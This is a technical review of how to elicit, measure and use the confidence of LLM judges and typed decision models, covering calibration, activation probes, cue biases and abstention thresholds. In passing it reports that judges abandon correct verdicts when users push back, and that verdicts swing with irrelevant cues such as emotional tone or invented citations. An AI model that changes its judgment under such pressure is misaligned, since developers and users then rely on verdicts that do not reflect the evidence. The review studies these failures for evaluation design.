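All three kinds of remark raised confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. The instruction to report internal probabilities had no significant effect on either.

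Oddly, even criticism raised the model's confidence, but by less than an irrelevant remark did, so tone may explain only part of the effect. Approval added 0.38 points and irrelevant text added 0.23, so more than half of the rise after approval could come from having any extra text. The changes are also small on a ten-point scale. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with token probability in this test, not with accuracy, so it doesn't show that the higher numbers were worse predictors of correct answers.

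The confidence scores in the prompt's worked examples also affected the models' own scores. These varied less when two examples had the same score, and tended to fall between 8 and 10 when an example had a very high score. A judge prompt in which every worked example ends with a confidence of 0.95 could easily have the same effect.

Some effects of wording are reasonable. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a statement before and after giving them information that made it more or less likely. In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction when the prompt introduced the information with "Someone said that" than when it presented the information as something learned. This makes sense because hearsay is weaker evidence.

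Conversational pressure can also change a judge's verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged judges' verdicts, sometimes by arguing for the opposite verdict. When judges changed their verdicts, they went from right to wrong far more often than the reverse. On the same items, yes-or-no verdicts and ratings on a scale also tended to change in opposite directions. A developer who asks a judge "Are you sure?" to get a better confidence number may therefore get a worse verdict.

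### Does asking for confidence change the answer?

Even a neutral request for confidence could change a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rerunning their classification tasks without the request, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. They used normalised accuracy, on which 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, scored 0.405 without the request and 0.405 or 0.413 with it, depending on the prompt. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.370 without it and 0.367 with it.

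The request slightly lowered the base models' average token probability for the chosen answer, from 0.617 to 0.569 or 0.596. Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the models people use as judges, showed no significant change.

This is reassuring but not conclusive for judges, because accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. A company that compares this month's judge verdicts with last month's would care about every change, including those that cancel out in the average.

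The models also wrote only an answer and then a number. Because the number came second, only the request for it could affect the answer. Many judge schemas put an explanation first, and a judge told to state its confidence might spend more of that explanation on doubts. Tian and colleagues' JSON format put the choice first, then the confidence and then the explanation, so doubts in the explanation couldn't change the choice.

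The models in this test had no "undecided" label, but other judges may have one. Adding a confidence field might lead such a judge to answer "supported" at 55% where it would otherwise have answered "undecided". It might equally make the judge more cautious, so that it answers "undecided" more often. Either change could greatly alter a reported total while barely affecting accuracy.

Another experiment in the same paper doesn't separate the effect of asking for confidence from the effect of using it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and took a vote. Majority voting was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 was right 78.3% of the time. But the unweighted votes came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. The improvement could come from the weights, from different answers under the new prompt, or from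 both. Counting the second set of votes without weights would have separated the two effects.

The direct test for a judge is to run the same items twice with the confidence field and twice without it. If verdicts differ more often between the two schemas than between two runs of the same schema, the field is changing them. The comparison should include the share of undecided verdicts.

### A probability for every option

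A model asked for a single confidence number can rate its chosen answer without comparing it much with the others. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) instead asked models to list every possible answer with probabilities that add up to 1. The answer with the highest probability counted as the model's choice. For open questions, where no list can be complete, the prompt added "None of the above" to cover everything else.

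The table compares this with asking for one answer and one confidence. The multiple-choice questions were mostly medical or academic, and the open ones required general knowledge or a diagnosis from a case report.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 72.0% → 71.4% | 0.263 → 0.136 | 0.648 → 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 67.2% → 66.9% | 0.277 → 0.100 | 0.679 → 0.718 |
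| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 53.5% → 54.5% | 0.425 → 0.202 | 0.658 → 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 30.3% → 32.4% | 0.630 → 0.331 | 0.645 → 0.681 |
| Qwen3-4B, olympiad mathematics | 73.4% → 67.0% | 0.239 → 0.305 | 0.741 → 0.653 |

Except in mathematics, calibration error fell by about half or more, with little change in accuracy. Some of that drop is expected, because these models were already overconfident and any probability given to another option must be taken from the first. The AUROC is a better test of whether the numbers became more informative. It rose a lot for GPT-4.1 on multiple choice and hardly at all for Qwen3-4B.

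On olympiad mathematics, every measure got worse, including the accuracy of the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model solving such a problem works toward one result and doesn't naturally come up with alternatives. Extra training that rewarded calibrated confidence reversed most of the decline, but developers usually can't train a commercial model this way. Results for similar methods are mixed on ordinary questions too. According to Jhang, *Just Ask for Calibration* found that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

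Without the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's calibration error on multiple choice rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When a program rescaled the probabilities afterwards instead, the error was 0.109, lower than with the rule, but the AUROC on open questions fell from 0.718 to 0.674.

Less extreme numbers aren't always better. Jhang tried a related method in which a model gives five weighted estimates of the same probability and a program averages them. Answers at the ends of the scale became less common in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in many set-ups the average also responded less to new information, by as much as 13.7 points. The statements had no known true probabilities, so the study can't show which of the two methods was more accurate.

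Judges seem well suited to stating a full distribution, because they usually have only a few labels. The schema for the bridge item could have three probability fields in place of one verdict and one confidence. Suppose a judge gives 0.50 to "supported", 0.45 to "undecided" and 0.05 to "refuted". This would indicate doubt about whether the source settles the question. Swapping the last two values would indicate that the source probably settles it, but that the direction is unclear. A single confidence of 0.50 would hide this difference. A JSON schema can't require the three fields to add up to 1, so the program that reads the output has to check the total. As with a single verdict, the list of labels must be complete.

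Wang and colleagues didn't test judges, and the gain may be smaller for a judge with only two labels, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. Hsiao's judges chose between two labels, and their calibration barely improved when they had to argue for both. Asking for a full distribution made the answers worse on only one task, but checking mathematical solutions resembles that task, so it would be safer to ask judges that do this for the verdict first and for the probabilities in a separate call.

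## Confidence taken from probabilities instead of words

An LLM judge's stated confidence can depend as much on its preference for certain round numbers and its readiness to commit as on its accuracy. A developer can instead read the probabilities the model gives each possible verdict, or the activations inside its network. Since September 2026, companies have also offered typed decision models, which return such probabilities directly.

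### From one score to a distribution

Just before a judge writes a score from 1 to 5, it has a probability for each of the five tokens. Most programs keep only the most probable score. *G-Eval* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early method for grading summaries and dialogue with GPT models, used all five. It multiplied each score by its probability and added up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p(k)$$

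In this invented example, a judge rates two answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.55 |
| Second answer | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.65 |

Keeping only the most probable score would produce a tie here, but the first answer has the higher weighted score. The probabilities also indicate how firm that preference is. If a program draws one score for each answer at random from these probabilities, the first answer scores higher 64% of the time, the second 8%, and the rest are ties.

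The weighted score doesn't measure uncertainty. A judge that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each has a weighted score of 3, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 3. The standard deviation is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a developer who wants a measure of confidence should keep the standard deviation along with the score. With labels such as "supported" and "refuted", the probability of the chosen label can serve as the confidence.

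### Why the mean beats the most probable score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the probability-weighted mean score with the most probable score, which G-Eval had not done. It tested GPT-4o and three open-weight judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test item was a pair of answers, one known to be better. A judge earned 1 point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set.

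The next table shows accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark when the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Most probable score, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Most probable score, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
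| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Much of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o gave scores without explanations, its most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. A longer scale did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, when it rated answers from 1 to 99.

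The mean helped less when the judge explained itself first, because the explanation narrowed the distribution. With all scores converted to a 0 to 1 scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. A judge could write many explanations of the same item, and they would lead to different verdicts. If R is one explanation, the probability of a verdict across all of them is:

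$$P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{item}) = \sum_R P(R \mid \text{item})\,P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{item}, R)$$

Once the judge has written an explanation, its token probabilities give only the probability of the verdict given that explanation. Suppose that on the bridge item a judge writes a favourable explanation 60% of the time and then answers "supported" with a probability of 0.99. The other 40% of the time, it writes an unfavourable one and answers "refuted" with a probability of 0.98. Over many runs it answers "supported" about 60% of the time, yet in nearly every run the verdict it gives has a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. Running the judge repeatedly and counting its verdicts would reveal the 60%, but would take several times as much compute.

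Leaving out the explanation can also lower accuracy. When the judges had to choose directly between two answers, they did better with an explanation, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. These judges are from 2024, and the benefit of skipping the explanation was much larger for the small ones than for GPT-4o. A developer using a current judge should test both versions before giving up explanations to get a wider distribution.

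### When the verdict token copies an earlier decision

Xu found an extreme case of this narrowing while examining the token probabilities of judges that took a side on conflicting evidence. These probabilities might show whether a judge that wrote "refutes" had nearly answered "conflicting".

Xu first told gpt-oss-120b to reply with a single letter standing for its verdict. The letter wasn't always the first token. The most likely alternatives to the letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, and the other verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. These probabilities mostly measured how the model formats a reply.

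Xu then went back to the normal prompt and read the token probabilities where the verdict begins in the JSON output. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of the responses, the judge had taken a side on a claim labelled "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of these. The schema put the reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict token only copied a decision already made in the explanation.

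Xu tested one model, but the same thing can happen with any judge that explains before it answers. Qi and colleagues found that judges' token probabilities exceed 0.999 in structured JSON, which fits this explanation. In such cases, a probability near 1 is not evidence that the judge never considered another label. A developer could ask for only the label in a separate call and read the probabilities there. But those probabilities would apply to a verdict given without reasoning, and that verdict might differ from the one the developer plans to use.

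### Reading the judge's activations

A judge's internal activations may still contain information about its uncertainty when the verdict token doesn't. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate how likely a judge's verdict was to be right. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe, by contrast, predicted which answer was better. The new probe takes the activations h at the last token, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results:

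$$\hat{p} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b to minimise the Brier score on verdicts already known to be right or wrong. It doesn't change the judge.

The researchers trained and tested the probes on separate parts of a collection of about 23,000 pairs of answers. Some pairs contained a correct and an incorrect answer, and others came with human preferences. They then tested the probes on JudgeBench and RewardBench, two benchmarks not used in training.

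The table compares the probe with stated confidence and with two methods that run the judge ten times. It gives the average calibration error for six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The consistency method uses the share of runs that agree with the judge's verdict as its confidence. The majority method replaces the verdict with the most common one and uses that verdict's share of the runs as its confidence.

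| Test set | Stated confidence | Consistency | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness pairs | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| Preference pairs | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe also needed only about a tenth of the computing power of the ten-run methods. The researchers' main measure, the Kuiper statistic, gave much the same results. It avoids bins by sorting the verdicts by confidence, keeping a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence, and taking the range of that total.

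RewardBench is the exception because it is easier. The judges were right so often that their high stated confidence was close to their accuracy, while the probe's estimates were too low. The probe gave high confidence to fewer verdicts, but those verdicts were more accurate. Radharapu and colleagues consider this underconfidence useful where a wrong verdict has serious consequences, such as in medicine or law. But it would also send more correct verdicts to human reviewers, so a developer with easy material may need to retrain or recalibrate the probe on it.

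The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled verdicts while the other methods used none. Recalibrating the stated confidence with the same labels would be a fairer test and might close much of the gap. The researchers also told every judge to express its uncertainty in words before its verdict, so the probe's estimates may partly reflect that wording. The probe did less well with GPT-OSS-20B, a judge not included in the table, and had the lowest calibration error on only one of the four test sets. A probe also needs the judge's activations, so it won't work with a judge available only through an API.

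### Models that return only probabilities

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Other companies and open-source developers soon offered similar models. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes the design these models share. Each takes a "state", which can be text or a data record, and one or more questions, each with its own list of options. It returns a probability for every option.

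For the bridge item, the state would contain the source and answer A. The question could be "Does the source support answer A?", with the options "supported", "refuted" and "undecided", each with a short definition. The model might return probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. The same request could include other questions, such as whether the answer names the designer, and the model would answer each one separately.

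A typed decision model can choose only from the options it is given and can't add one or reply in its own words. A program can therefore act on the probabilities without interpreting any text, for example by accepting every verdict with a probability above 0.9. Unlike an ordinary classifier, whose developers fix its labels in training, a typed decision model accepts a new list of labels with each request. As with constrained decoding, the list has to include every label that could be correct.

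Jev's internal design isn't public. Several open models are ordinary language models that compute the token probabilities of the option labels and rescale them to add up to 1. This is close to reading a judgment distribution without an explanation, so the method is not as new as the product. Tang and Zheng reviewed the first 28 papers on these models, which appeared between 19 and 24 September. Only five papers compared the models with ordinary label probabilities, and those five showed no independent accuracy advantage for the new output. Yu and Yao's paper, one of the five, found that both methods reached 76.1% accuracy with the same underlying model.

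TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated but has published no results on public benchmarks. Independent results are mixed. In a study of detecting alignment failures, Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error for Jev of 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. As with easy and hard items, errors in opposite directions offset each other in the pooled figure.

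### Cheap judges that cues can mislead

Lukassen and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of typed decision models with LLM judges. In most of their tests, they added an irrelevant cue to a pair of answers, counted how often the verdict changed, and subtracted how often it changed when they repeated the original prompt. They counted a judge as biased only if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5% of prompts.

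Emotional rewriting had the strongest effect, lowering a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both original answers in a pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The rewriting may also have made it less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The LLM judges from 2026 were also biased in this test.

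Other cues affected the two groups differently. A prompt claiming that most people preferred the worse answer led Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, to wrongly change about 6 verdicts in 100. Two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B wrongly changed 26 and 27 in 100. Their extra training may have added this bias, but they also received a different form of request and wrote no explanation. Padding the better answer misled all five of the 2026 LLM judges but only three of the eight typed decision models.

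Well-calibrated models could still be biased. The table shows five of the eight models, with accuracy and calibration error measured on ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average wrong reactions to cues, per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78% | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 0.07 | 11.2 |
| D1 | 75% | 0.07 | 11.7 |
| Clef | 75% | 0.18 | 11.8 |
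| Solar Decide | 67% | 0.25 | 7.8 |

Solar Decide looks the least biased, but it changed about one verdict in ten when given the same prompt again, and this noise made its biases hard to measure.

A low probability gave some warning that a verdict could be reversed. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or an invented citation on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. A typical model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the citation was on the better answer, and rose to 81% when it was on the worse one. The models seemed to distrust the citations, some of which were implausible. If a test added citations only to worse answers, this distrust would look like good judgment.

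A typical 2026 LLM judge cost about $1.50 per 1,000 verdicts, 37 times as much as a typical typed decision model at $0.04, and took six times as long. Most of the extra cost came from writing explanations. The typed model is cheap enough that a developer can submit each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, which removes position bias.

### Too modest and too sure

Even without a misleading cue, the probabilities can cause bad decisions. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and five open models on tasks such as ranking support tickets and detecting phishing emails. The models classified messages rather than judging AI-written text, but they returned the same kind of output as a judge. A program generated the messages so that a stated rule determined each correct label.

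The priority of a ticket, for example, depended on how urgent the problem was, whether the customer was angry, and what kind of account they had. Rewording this rule without changing its meaning moved Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and that of three open models called Kev by 12 to 18 points. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how well a model applies a rule.

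In the main calibration test, Jev was underconfident on every question. Its confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But a program that weighs one kind of error against another needs accurate probabilities. If missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag every email with at least a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being phishing. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher chance than that, so the program flagged 498 of 500 emails.

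The ticket task had a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues set the penalty for ranking a ticket too low at twice the penalty for ranking it too high. Always taking Jev's top answer led to 1,080 penalty points per 10,000 tickets, while choosing the priority with the lowest expected penalty led to 2,300. For example, if Jev assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right level and 0.4 to the next level up, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the right level and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the higher one, so the program chooses the higher one. With accurate probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it would have chosen the right level. Using the probabilities clearly reduced the penalty for two of the Kev models, whose top answers were often wrong.

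Jev was also overconfident when evidence was missing. The researchers removed the account information from some tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. On average, Jev gave one level a probability of 0.89, while the Kev models split their probability between the two.

Temperature scaling can't correct both errors. Making Jev more confident requires a temperature below 1, which would also raise the 0.89. With two options and a temperature of 0.7, for example, it would become 0.95. A developer would have to detect missing information separately, perhaps with another question in the same request.

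### The same mistakes as LLM judges

A cheap typed decision model might work well alongside an LLM judge if the two made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the typed models Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three LLM judges from the cheaper product lines of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five applied the same rubric criteria to nine sets of human-rated texts, including chemistry answers, health advice and learners' essays, so each typed model had 27 comparisons with an LLM judge.

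Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. Many of the other comparisons were too imprecise to show that the judges were equally good, but neither typed model was clearly worse overall. The LLM judges cost 29 to 357 times as much when they graded one criterion at a time.

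The mistakes, however, were largely the same. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets rated on a scale, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these errors (96.0%). If their errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

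For some of these "errors", the models may have agreed on a defensible rating that differed from the average human one. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. Either way, agreement between a typed decision model and an LLM judge is weak evidence that a verdict matches what people would say.

This limits how useful Jev's confidence can be. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven sets rated on a scale, so it ranked right ratings above wrong ones somewhat better than chance, but it was 0.49 on the seventh, the learners' essays. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three LLM judges saved money, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen on the test data. Jev's confident errors are not passed on, and the LLM judge would probably have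 repeated them.

### What a native probability solves

A native probability solves most of the practical problems of stated confidence. Every allowed option gets a number, the output is always valid, and the result doesn't depend on which explanation the model wrote. It also takes little compute and is usually almost the same when the judge is run again. In many tests it ranked verdicts well enough to help a reviewer decide what to check first.

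But a model that repeats its choices isn't necessarily reliable. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three typed decision models on choosing the funnier of two short texts. When the same request was repeated, the Decider changed at most 0.08% of its choices. When a false claim that readers preferred one text was switched to favor the other, it changed 40.4%. Another model, Clef Flash, was asked to pick the more helpful of two responses and, in a separate request, the less helpful one. It chose the same response both times for 68% of the pairs.

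Using native probabilities also doesn't ensure that a model can identify cases where neither side deserves to win. Agrawal and Mamidi added a "no preference" option, but none of the three models chose it on any of the 53 pairs of responses where people's preferences balanced out. The models used it more for humour. On 187 pairs where most people had found neither text funnier, the Decider chose it 88 times, Jev 43 times and Clef Flash 19 times. The 53 pairs may not all have been ties, because strong preferences in opposite directions can also balance out. Still, a developer who adds an "undecided" option has to test whether the model chooses it on items where people have agreed that it is the right answer.

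## Using confidence to decide when a judge should abstain

A program can withhold verdicts when the judge's confidence is below a threshold and pass those items to a person. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than a human review.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers on automatic recognition from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If p is the probability that the judge's preferred verdict is right, issuing that verdict costs 1 − p on average. The judge should issue it when this is no more than the cost of abstaining:

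$$1 - p \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1 - c$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) shows that the rule holds for any number of labels, with p as the probability of the most likely label. Setting c to 1/(1 + L) gives the L/(1 + L) threshold from the section on forced choice.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs a company $10 and a review costs $2.50, so c is 0.25 and the threshold is 75%. If the judge has a 90% chance of being right, issuing the verdict costs $1 on average, which is less than a review. At 70%, it costs $3, so the item should go to a person. The program only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

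The program must still place the real probability on the correct side of the threshold, and stated confidence can put it on the wrong side. The judge in the earlier 100-verdict example stated confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, but was right on 80%, 70% and 60% of those verdicts. A program that uses the stated numbers issues the top two groups, which leads to 21 errors and ten reviews, for a total of $235. With the real accuracies, it would issue only the top group, which leads to 12 errors and 40 reviews, for $220. Issuing everything would cost $250. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each label.

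Separate thresholds are also necessary when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let p now be the probability that an item deserves to pass. If a false pass costs a, a false failure costs b and a review costs r, then:

$$\text{pass if } p \ge 1 - \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \text{fail if } p \le \frac{r}{b}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

If a false pass costs $50, a false failure still costs $10 and a review costs $2.50, the judge should pass an item only when p is at least 95% and fail it only when p is at most 25%. An item with a 90% chance of deserving to pass now goes to a person, because passing it would cost $5 on average. The judge therefore needs 95% confidence in a "pass" and 75% confidence in a "fail". Using one threshold for both verdicts would either let through too many bad items or send too many clear failures for review.

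### Coverage and error

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate only to the extent that the judge is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. The next table compares the judge from the 100-verdict example with an invented judge that is also right on 75 verdicts and states the same confidences, but more often assigns the higher ones to right verdicts.

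| Verdicts issued | Coverage | Error rate, original judge | Error rate, better-ranking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.95 or 0.85 | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| All | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Withholding 40% of the verdicts barely lowers the first judge's error rate. Recalibrating the judge would let the company find the cheapest threshold, but lowering these error rates requires a confidence signal with a higher AUROC.

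### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer can find a threshold by having people label some items and checking the judge's errors above each possible cut-off. Choosing the lowest cut-off with an acceptable error rate is risky, because that rate may be low by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a stricter procedure. The developer chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. For a threshold λ, let n be the number of labelled items with confidence of at least λ, and k the number of those on which the judge disagrees with people. The procedure calculates the highest true disagreement rate that remains plausible:

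$$\hat{R}^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n verdicts if the true disagreement rate is R. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops when this upper bound first exceeds α. Because the order of the tests is fixed and testing stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds doesn't require a further correction.

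In this invented example, people have labelled 500 items, and α and δ are both 10%.

| Threshold | Verdicts issued | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 10.3% |

The procedure sets the threshold at 0.90, which gives 40% coverage. The observed error rate at 0.85 is also below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. Even a judge that made no mistakes would need at least 22 labelled verdicts above the threshold to pass this test.

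A threshold chosen this way has at least a 90% chance of keeping the judge's rate of disagreement with the majority of human raters at or below 10%. A developer who calibrates once can't tell whether their threshold is one that fails to do so. The rate is also an average over all issued verdicts, so the judge could disagree with raters far more often on one kind of item. The majority of raters may also be wrong, so the guarantee covers agreement with them and not the correctness of the verdicts.

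Jung and colleagues used three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judged every pair of answers first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low, it went to GPT-4. The system abstained if GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either. They calibrated each judge on the pairs that earlier judges had left undecided, and divided δ among the three judges.

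On Chatbot Arena pairs with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade issued verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 met the target in 54.4% of splits when its confidence threshold was chosen by observed error alone, and in 0.1% when the threshold was set at 0.85 on the assumption that its confidence was perfectly calibrated.

### How the confidence signal affects coverage

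The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence signal, but coverage may then be tiny. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a signal called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees five examples of one person's preferences and predicts that person's verdict on the new pair. It does this for five people, and its confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict. For GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, this signal's AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.550 for stated confidence and 0.642 for the probability of the verdict.

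Simulating people's preferences may matter less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the improvement over the verdict's probability apparently came from averaging over several prompts with examples. Averaging over five simulated people instead of using one raised the cascade's coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled its cost.

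### When new items differ from the labelled ones

The proof assumes the labelled items are a random sample of the kind of items the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another.

| Target agreement | Average agreement reached | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
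| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The thresholds still worked, although raising agreement by the last few points greatly reduced coverage. Both groups of answers came from the same site, so this is weak evidence about how a judge calibrated on chat replies would perform on medical summaries.

### Searching for evidence before abstaining

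If a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may be better than abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four small open-weight judges whether a model's answers to factual questions were correct. The judge first answered from memory. If its uncertainty was above a threshold t₁, a program searched the web and the judge tried again with the top three results. If its uncertainty was then above a second threshold, t₂, it abstained. Uncertainty was the entropy of the token probabilities for "True" and "False", which is 0 when the judge is certain and highest when each has a probability of 50%. The judge gave its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't reduce the measured uncertainty.

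The researchers chose the pair of thresholds that gave the highest coverage while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below the target. This bound was similar to Jung and colleagues' bound. The next table shows coverage at a target error rate of 20% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to two sets of questions.

| Procedure | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 59% | 5% |
| Second prompt with no search results | 83% | 57% |
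| Second prompt with search results | 100% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, the second prompt raised coverage by 52 points without any evidence, and including search results added only 17 more. Much of the gain therefore came from the wording of the second prompt or from having a second attempt, although Badshah and colleagues attribute it to the evidence. The wording probably mattered more, because coverage reached only 7% when the judge simply checked its own verdict in a second attempt.

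The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure searches thousands of pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, which may have passed by luck. Correcting for this search makes the guarantee valid but reduces coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. Badshah and colleagues reasonably argue that the correction is too strict, because neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same items. They used the uncorrected version for their main results, where the average error rate over 100 splits never exceeded the target. But the guarantee is that 95% of individual splits meet the target, and an average below the target doesn't show this.

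Most of the labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so the measured error rate is disagreement with that model. The choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of judge. When exact word matching was used instead, a larger judge's coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% error target fell from 56% to zero, because exact matching counted many correct answers as wrong.

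Search results change over time, which could also invalidate the thresholds. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the top pages were different, but the average error rates stayed below the target. They advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model whose answers it evaluates.

### Picking a holding when none is right

An "undecided" option and a confidence threshold may both fail when none of the other answers is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and chooses which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) matches the cited case. The study replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added a "none of these" option to every item. The models were choosing legal authorities rather than judging text, but LLM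 judges often have to check whether a source supports a claim.

The six LLMs that generate text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one. Jev, the most cautious of four typed decision models, did so in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that had a correct holding. Every text-generating LLM wrongly answered "none" in fewer than 8% of those items.

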